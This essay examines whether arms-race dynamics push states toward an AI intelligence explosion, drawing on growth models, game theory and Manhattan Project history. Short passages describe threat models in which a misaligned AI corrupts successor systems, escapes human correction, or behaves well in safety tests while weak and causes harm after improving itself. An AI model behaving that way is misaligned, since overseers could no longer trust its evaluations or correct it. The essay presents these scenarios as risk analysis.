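# Does Military Rivalry Speed Up or Hold Back a Dangerous Intelligence Explosion?

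## What an intelligence explosion is, and what history can say about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over AI research, so that each generation builds a more capable one and progress speeds up. A government might want to reach an intelligence explosion before its enemies do. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong have argued that states in an arms race, where each side builds because of what it believes the other is building, would push towards it recklessly, much as the United States rushed to build the atomic bomb in wartime. The opposing view is that rivals hinder each other's progress.

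The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good left implicit that this step repeats, but Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where one system builds a second, which builds a third. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered how far the process might go, describing a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

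Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion would be rapid progress from AGI to superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An explosion therefore need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

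### When the feedback accelerates

Handing AI research to AI does not guarantee acceleration, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Ord starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects the speed of further progress. Suppose A doubles. If r equals 1, the speed of progress also doubles, and capability grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the percentage rate falls and the feedback fades. The percentage rate rises only if r is greater than 1.

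Ord also gives a formula for r in a simplified case, where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and A is how efficiently they use those chips. In this case r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is the gain from adding researchers and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The gain from adding researchers is usually less than proportional because they get in each other's way. Acceleration requires λ to be larger than β.

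Taken literally, an r above 1 means that capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Real feedback comes in steps, because developers must design, train and test a new model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time", and proves that capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks the generation time will more probably reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that capability will at first grow at the pace of human research, then accelerate as machines take over, settle at a much faster steady rate and finally level off.

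That would still be fast enough to matter between rivals. A tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress every year, so a country six months behind would trail by what used to be five years of progress.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2025) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about how their intelligence would then grow. Thorstad argues that progress gets harder because researchers pick the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014 only by adding large amounts of labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.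 Fast growth also tends to stop, as it did for the world's population, which a famous 1960 model projected would reach infinity in 2026.

In terms of Ord's formula, Thorstad argues that β is large. His examples are good evidence for this, but they come from fields where the product does none of the research. A better AI system, unlike a better drug, might help develop its successor. Only measurement can show whether this extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad is also arguing against growth that lasts until machines exceed humans by orders of magnitude. A much shorter burst could upset a military balance without contradicting his argument.

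AI researchers have been divided. In a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly right, much as in 2016. Those answers predate the systems that now write most of the code at some laboratories.

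### Where the feedback stands in late 2026

*The Age When AI Develops AI* (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, cites two of Anthropic's own figures on how much of its work AI does. AI wrote over 80% of the code that developers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, approved in May 2026, up from under 10% in January 2025. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with humans only supervising rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

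The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress, however, because much of the work evidently waits on other things. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic because people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. The company's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

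A team of nine economists has tried to work out whether the loop now sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows,
- how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable,
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

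The product must exceed 1 for AI to keep accelerating without more people or chips from outside. (They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme where capability goes to infinity. The looser sense is the useful one for questions of rivalry.)

Cunningham and colleagues set the return on research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. To keep each round of gains from being smaller than the last, one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5). From what engineers report about their own speed, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding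 agents arrived. Multiplying the three quantities gives roughly 0.6, which means that AI is speeding up AI research but each round of gains produces a smaller one.

The result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using it instead of the threefold figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But the threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, each unit of it produces less progress and the threshold rises. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose"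 and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, since returns can rise or fall later.

Several things could hold back the loop even if AI agents keep improving. Experiments need chips, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Good data may run short, and agents may lack the judgement to choose worthwhile problems. The acceleration may also stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at tuning algorithms but little better at anything else, in which case a state that won the race might gain little for its armed forces.

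Forecasts from inside the industry go further than these measurements. Jeong reports that 22 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that within two years AI could carry out most AI research projects that now take people months. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. These people know the systems well and their forecasts deserve weight, but the forecasts do not show that AI is already improving itself in a closed loop.

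### Three ways it could be destructive

One danger is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Acceleration makes this danger worse. Ord notes that it leaves less time for safety research relative to the growth of capabilities, and that a single misaligned system (one whose goals differ from its makers') could deliberately corrupt every system it helps to build. Larger jumps between models also deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

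The winner could dominate everyone else without any such failure, by using an AI that does as its owners ask. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists this "human takeover" separately from takeover by AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the same distinction in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He says that if the laboratories do learn to control superintelligence, a handful of people will hold more concentrated power than anyone in history.

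War between rivals could come before anybody has superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can look at the same situation and both expect to win. A state that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent, because a rival's AI might find its submarines, has a reason to act early in a crisis even if the fear is mistaken. Faster events would add to the strain. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

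These dangers need to be considered separately because a measure that reduces one can increase another. Whether rivalry makes things safer therefore depends on which danger is meant. If a rival steals the leader's AI system, the leader is less likely to dominate, but two owners might now lose control of it. A threat to bomb data centres may slow the research but also make war more likely.

### What rivals do, and what to ask of each case

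Rendall and colleagues note a dispute over how much a leading state could really gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. A countermeasure here is anything a rival does to slow a technology, copy it, blunt it in use or make its use too costly. History offers five main kinds:

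- Copying: Soviet spies passed American atomic bomb designs to Moscow.
- Sabotage: Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water cells at Vemork in 1943 to hinder German nuclear research.
- Counter-weapons: British bombers dropped strips of metal foil to confuse German radar.
- Threats of war: Israeli governments warned for years that they would bomb Iran's nuclear sites sooner than let Iran build a weapon.
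- Bargaining: the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

Four questions help to judge what rivalry and countermeasures did in any one case.

To judge whether rivalry brought the technology forward, we have to guess what would have happened without the rival. Somebody might have built the same thing later and more cheaply.

To judge whether military rivalry made developers accept hazards they would otherwise have refused, we need cases where people knew about a danger at the time and went ahead because of what the enemy might be doing. A hazard that nobody had noticed can't be used to show the effect of rivalry.

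A countermeasure such as a raid can delay a programme by months. It can also make little difference because the programme was already stuck, or lead the victim to rebuild faster and in secret.

How long did the lead last, and what did its holder gain from it? A lead is how long one side has a capability before its nearest rival gets it. The important question is whether the holder could use that time to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, or only something smaller, such as a won campaign or a better treaty.

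The historical cases are a biased sample. The atomic bomb, the heavy-water raids, radar, the hydrogen bomb and the strikes on Iraq and Iran are famous because something dramatic happened. Historians have far less to say about weapons that governments quietly dropped, or about sabotage so discreet that the victims blamed their own engineers. A few famous cases can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

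A more important difference is that no past weapon improved itself. An atomic bomb does not help to design the next bomb, and a country that fell behind could study what the leader had done and catch up. Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, so short leads in the past are weak evidence that a lead in an intelligence explosion would be short. The historical cases apply more directly to the period before AI self-improvement sustains itself, while progress still depends on people, chips and electricity that a rival can poach, block or bomb. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, AI development was still in that period in September 2026.

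## The argument that rivalry drives states towards an intelligence explosion

People may one day be able to start an intelligence explosion and choose not to. Chalmers called the reasons that might stop them "motivational defeaters". Humanity could see the danger and restrict, slow or closely manage AI research. The argument from rivalry is that hostile governments would not hold back, because each would fear that another might start an intelligence explosion first.

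Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, described an existing dispute over regulation. Some writers wanted governments to slow AI research, to leave time for making intelligent machines safe. Others answered that this would fail because jurisdictions compete, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how far AI resembles nuclear weapons. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong set out the military side of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

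1. A state that leads in AI could start an intelligence explosion and then develop new weapons much faster than anyone else.
2. A rival only months behind could fall so many generations behind that the leader could safely disarm it, even if it had nuclear weapons.
3. Governments that distrust their rivals will not want them to have such power, and ambitious governments will want it for themselves. Both have reason to hurry.
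4. Precautions take time. An accident would threaten everybody, while the gains from coming first would go mostly to the winner, so each government takes fewer precautions than all of them together would want.
5. A treaty could end the race, but governments would struggle to tell whether the others were keeping to it.

Shulman and Armstrong worry that one state's faster research could produce many generations of new weapons before a rival had begun its own intelligence explosion. The argument does not depend on drones or robot soldiers. They think a state slightly behind in drones could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

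The argument depends on governments believing that an explosion is possible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Disbelief would weaken the motive to race, but also the motive to take precautions.

### Three contrasts with nuclear weapons

Shulman and Armstrong argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways, two of which make a race more dangerous and one of which makes it harder to stop.

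A small lead could matter far more in an intelligence explosion than it did in the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the Americans did not use those four years to prevent it. Stopping the Soviet programme by force would have been very expensive and killed many people. Shulman and Armstrong think an intelligence explosion could let the leading state keep its monopoly for much less money and with far fewer deaths.

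Developing AI could itself be catastrophic, whereas a nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it. Shulman and Armstrong expect that careful developers with plenty of time could avoid disaster by replacing risky designs with safer ones. A race would make this harder. Giving AI systems more computing power speeds up research, but the systems then work too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise in detail. Safety tests may also mislead, since a system with harmful goals could behave well while it is weak and cause harm once it has improved itself.

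Rivalry favours the least cautious competitor, because whoever thinks the danger is smallest will accept the most risk and tends to take the lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have afforded to compete at the frontier, so the survey is better evidence that such attitudes exist than that a reckless project would win.

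AI treaties are harder to verify than nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout a country. Punishing a violation might also be impossible, because a state that completed an intelligence explosion in secret could be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

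This contrast looks weaker than it did in 2011. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) limits its analysis to two states because so few places have the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require. Large data centres are easier to find than a few researchers with ordinary computers. But Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

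Shulman and Armstrong argued that states have more to gain from an agreement to control AI than from one to control nuclear weapons. Deterrence has let states tolerate another nuclear power, but an intelligence explosion in any country could endanger all of them. An AI agreement would also be harder to enforce, but Shulman and Armstrong did not conclude that a race was inevitable.

### What a six-month lead is worth

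Suppose a leader starts an intelligence explosion today and its rival reaches the same starting point in six months. By then, the leader has gained half a year multiplied by the speed of its research. If the rival steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to put it to work on equally good computers, only one month of progress separates them. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast research would run.

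| Speed of the leader's research | Lead over a rival six months behind | Lead over a thief one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 months of progress | 1 month |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years | 10 months |
| 30 times as fast | 15 years | 2 years 6 months |

The gaps are in years of progress at the old pace. Theft cuts each gap by five-sixths, but the thief also needs enough chips to keep up. If the leader's research runs at ten times the old pace and the thief's at only five times, the gap grows by five years of progress each year.

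A gradual start makes the gap smaller at first. If the leader's speed climbs steadily from one to ten times the old rate over the six months, it averages five and a half times, and the leader gains two years and nine months of progress instead of five years. The gap keeps widening while the rival goes through the same slow start, and reaches five years once both are at full speed. A lower top speed keeps the gap smaller even after both reach it. At twice the old speed, a six-month lead never amounts to more than a year of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe that AI had even doubled the speed of its research.

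In every row of the middle column, the lead is six months in calendar time, so a rival that can continue its work reaches each stage half a year after the leader. A leader that wants to dominate must therefore turn its research into usable military power within six months, or use that time to stop the rival. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. If factories and weapons tests do not also speed up tenfold, five years of research progress could produce much less than five years' worth of new weapons. The step from a research lead to the ability to disarm a nuclear power is the least certain part of Shulman and Armstrong's argument.

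### A mathematical model of the race

The claim that competition makes developers cut precautions does not depend on such a large military advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works it out in a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

There are n teams. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its safety level, s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

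Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. Teams do not care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason like the people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. That attitude corresponds to an enmity of at least 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

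The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose s = µ / (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (e × n − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its margin over the team in second place.

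A team takes full precautions whenever the formula gives 1 or more.

When µ = 2, the difference between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as the difference between full precautions and none. If five teams then compete with full enmity (e = 1), and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets its safety at 2 / (1 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

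The teams stop at 0.4 because cutting safety further would gain them no more than they lose. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01 from there, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, and since winning is worth 0.4 to it, it gains 0.002. It also loses 0.002, because in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. Above 0.4 the gain would be larger than the loss, so every team would continue cutting.

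Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster, still with µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show what raises or lowers the risk. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e in a real race.

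Adding teams raises the risk because a team's own recklessness harms that team only when it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Enmity also raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

Information about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about them has no special reason to gamble, but one that learns it is weak can win only if its rivals are weak too, and it then has to cut precautions to stay ahead of them. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose two teams with full enmity are 0.3 apart in capability. If the leader set its safety above 0.3, the second team could overtake it by taking very few precautions and still have some chance of success, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster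 is 70%.

However, public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little. More teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the winner among more teams is less likely to have low capability.

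The last of the three formulas also supports an argument for racing, because the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for this reason. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it for safety. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) quotes him calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

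But a state has to race to get such a lead, and its rival may respond by racing too. The leading state must also choose to use its lead for safety, which Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump administration would do.

### When it helps to know how a rival is doing

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that luck changes the result about information. They keep most of the model for two states but add a parameter, m, for "decisiveness", or how reliably the higher-scoring state wins. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

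Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6. In a close race that depends heavily on luck, cutting precautions does little to improve a state's chances, so both states soon become more careful. Openness also lets a state that is far behind see that it has little to gain from taking risks. Part of the earlier result still holds, in that the risk is never higher when states know nothing than when each knows only its own capability. They point out that real states usually have at least some idea of their own abilities.

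They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a field's development and high near the end, when researchers know what remains to be done. On this view, governments should be open about their progress while a technology is still uncertain, but openness becomes more dangerous as the technology nears completion. Exaggerating how certain the technology is could also make the race more dangerous, because states have more reason to cut corners when they believe small efforts will decide the outcome.

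Their historical examples give the model only loose support. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case where a state took risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. The episode shows that such a mistake can speed up a weapons programme, but not how far the Americans lowered their safety standards, which is what the model is about.

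Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both sides carry out hazardous tests, so the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. This may describe AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laboratory could lose control of a system before anyone has won.

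### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

A team with an enmity of 1 regards human extinction as no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues let governments fear extinction more than a rival's victory. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make the technology completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. Let C measure how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the difference between victory and defeat. Using the authors' formulas, with their lower setting for uncertainty about the technology, gives three ranges:

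- When C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races.
- When C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The lowest range is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing. The middle range is a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to race unless it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. It argues that these assumptions tempt the United States to race but also make racing extremely dangerous, because of the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

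The distinction affects what diplomacy could achieve. Governments in a trust dilemma need good evidence that the other side has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence would only make racing more tempting, so an agreement would have to include penalties.

The results of Roussel and colleagues depend on the assumption that a mutual pause removes all danger and still leaves one state with safe superintelligence. If pausing only reduced the danger, or if the technology might never become safe, pausing would be less attractive and C would have to be higher. The two states may also choose differently when one is ahead. A leader can pause and still expect to win, while a laggard may see the pause as its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite the safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023,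 beginning with the United Kingdom's. But founding an institute requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that a government would give up a military lead.

### What happens when rivals can do more than race

Competitors in the original model choose their precautions once and make no other decisions. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that a laboratory may spend far more on safety once its leaders believe that their current work endangers everyone. Another suggested that developers need some kinds of safety to build something that works. Governments also have little use for a weapon that does not obey them. Both commenters' points suggest that the model overstates the danger, at least for faults that developers can see. The points apply less to the AI that Shulman and Armstrong feared, which passes its tests while it is weak.

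The model also leaves out copying, sabotage and bargaining.

If the loser expects to steal or reproduce the winner's AI soon after the race, losing harms it less, which reduces the risk of disaster in the same way as lower enmity. In the example with two teams and public capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Theft during the race raises the risk because it narrows the leader's margin. The leader's safety is its margin divided by enmity (Δ / e), so a theft that halved the margin would cancel the benefit of halving enmity.

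The effect of sabotage depends on which team it hits. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, the leader sets its safety at 0.6. An attack that lowers the leader's capability by 0.4 cuts its lead to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. The same attack on the second team widens the lead to 1, and the leader takes full precautions. But the model doesn't include time, so it leaves out any benefit from delay. A year's delay could be valuable if people used it for safety research or negotiation. The model also doesn't let teams threaten to sabotage a rival only if it becomes reckless. Such a threat would make caution more attractive if the rival believed it.

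Bargaining should reduce the risk, since every team does worse in the equilibrium than it would if all agreed to take full precautions. In the five-team example, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance of success if it does, so its expected payoff is 0.08. Under an agreement to take full precautions, it would be 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race but do not model them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, comes closer to modelling them and finds that risks which accumulate and threaten everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

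Teams would still be tempted to cheat. A team that secretly lowered its safety from 1 to 0.99 would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the added danger. Preventing this would take the kind of inspection that Shulman and Armstrong called "incredibly intrusive". Inspections would also reveal how capable each team was. If the agreement later collapsed, the teams would race with that knowledge, which in the two-team example with full enmity raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

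## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who know how many rivals they face, the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb did not know whether they had a serious rival. Their fear that Germany was ahead helped turn a small research effort into the largest industrial project the world had yet seen. Meanwhile, Germany was deciding that a bomb would take too long to build to affect the war.

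### From a letter to a crash programme

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom and release some of its energy, a process called fission. If each split atom frees enough neutrons to split more than one other, the number of splitting atoms grows exponentially in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it because he saw that it could power a bomb. After Hahn's discovery, the idea was too obvious to hide. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week, and Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the key measurement in April 1939. The Germans held a secret meeting about fission a week later, and their war office started a project at once.

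Szilard, by then in New York, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter in August 1939 alerting President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October. Fear of Germany had started the project but had not yet made it urgent. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. The whole American effort spent about $15 million in its first three years.

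Officials had no good evidence that anybody could build a bomb in time for the war until it came from Britain. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope suitable for a bomb, and a French physicist had estimated in 1939 that a bomb would need tons of uranium. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, calculated that "a pound or two" of uranium-235 would be enough. The British government formed the MAUD committee to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practical. It thought that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants eventually cost more than 40 times as much, so a more accurate estimate might have put governments off.

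The British sent their report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, what the British had found, and both men lobbied for a much larger effort. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. In mid-1942 the Americans moved from research to production, and in September the project received top priority for supplies and a new head, General Leslie Groves. Fermi's team in Chicago did not produce the first chain reaction until that December.

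The order of events suggests that rivalry alone was not enough. The Americans had feared a German bomb since 1939, but they committed to building their own only after Britain had shown them that a bomb was feasible. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have finished one during the war without British help.

### What the money bought

From September 1942 to August 1945 the Americans spent more than 100 times as much as in the three years before. The total came to about $1.83 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 prices. At the peak in June 1944, a little over 125,000 people worked on the project, about one in every 500 American workers. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 people worked on it at some point.

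The project took about 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, its most expensive year, and its total cost equalled about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Other figures are harder to trust. Boaz Barak's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) gives "almost 1 percent", which is the total cost, rounded up, as a share of one year's GDP. An early passage in Ord's study puts peak spending at a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05%, but his detailed accounts support 0.4%.

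Barak, a computer scientist, attributes most of this cost to the deadline. When several methods were available, the managers pursued all of them at once so that the project could continue if some failed. When they could save either money or time, they saved time. The electromagnetic plant needed more copper than they could get, so the Treasury lent them 15,000 tons of silver to use instead. These choices made the project a crash programme, one that accepts waste and parallel effort to finish as early as possible.

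The Americans developed two kinds of bomb. A uranium bomb was easy to design, because it only had to fire one piece of uranium-235 at another down a gun barrel. But uranium-235 was hard to obtain. It is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so engineers had to separate the atoms by their tiny difference in weight. Plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor, is chemically different from uranium and much easier to extract, but a plutonium bomb was far harder to design.

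The Americans built two enormous plants to purify uranium, each of which took about a quarter of the project's budget. One pushed uranium gas through barriers, and the other bent beams of uranium atoms with magnets. Late in the war, engineers realised that each method worked best at a different stage of purification, so they joined the plants in sequence. A small third plant, which had looked useless because it could not purify uranium far enough on its own, could now do the first stage.

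Working on both bombs also protected the project when reactor-made plutonium proved unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. It contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early, so the bomb would have fizzled. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had already begun to consider implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. They could work on this difficult design knowing that the uranium bomb did not depend on it. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but both types of bomb were ready at almost the same time. The Americans dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

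Haste led the Americans to give up on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it, after trouble with an early design. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the machines turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the wartime project's methods.

### How much later the bomb would have come

Barak guesses that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived "several years" later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He points out that scientists in at least six countries independently saw that a bomb was possible, and that many governments later built or came close to building one at much lower cost. He infers that new technologies generally become exponentially cheaper to achieve over time. The history of the centrifuge fits this pattern well.

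*The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay in the newsletter *Slow Boring*, describes how the same science might have developed in peacetime. Reactors were expensive, and without military money, universities and governments would have built a few for research over several years. They would first have asked whether fission could produce affordable electricity. One could similarly argue that the bomb would have taken a decade longer, because few peacetime governments would have spent 0.4% of GDP on a weapon that might not work.

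These estimates are informed guesses at best. Later bomb programs are a poor guide, because Britain, France and China, which first tested bombs in 1952, 1960 and 1964, all knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Ord counts that fact among the project's most important secrets. Before 1945, a government had to spend a fortune without knowing whether any amount of money would be enough.

The estimates also measure the effect of the whole war, which is larger than the effect of fearing a German bomb. A country at war with Japan and Germany had reasons to want a powerful new weapon regardless of what German physicists were doing. The fear mattered most at the beginning, when it led Szilard, Frisch and Peierls to approach governments that had not thought of a bomb.

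### What the Allies knew about the German project

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory where Fermi worked, wrote on 22 June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs were expected to be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed the Germans were equally clever and had started earlier. His warning also strengthened his case for more money.

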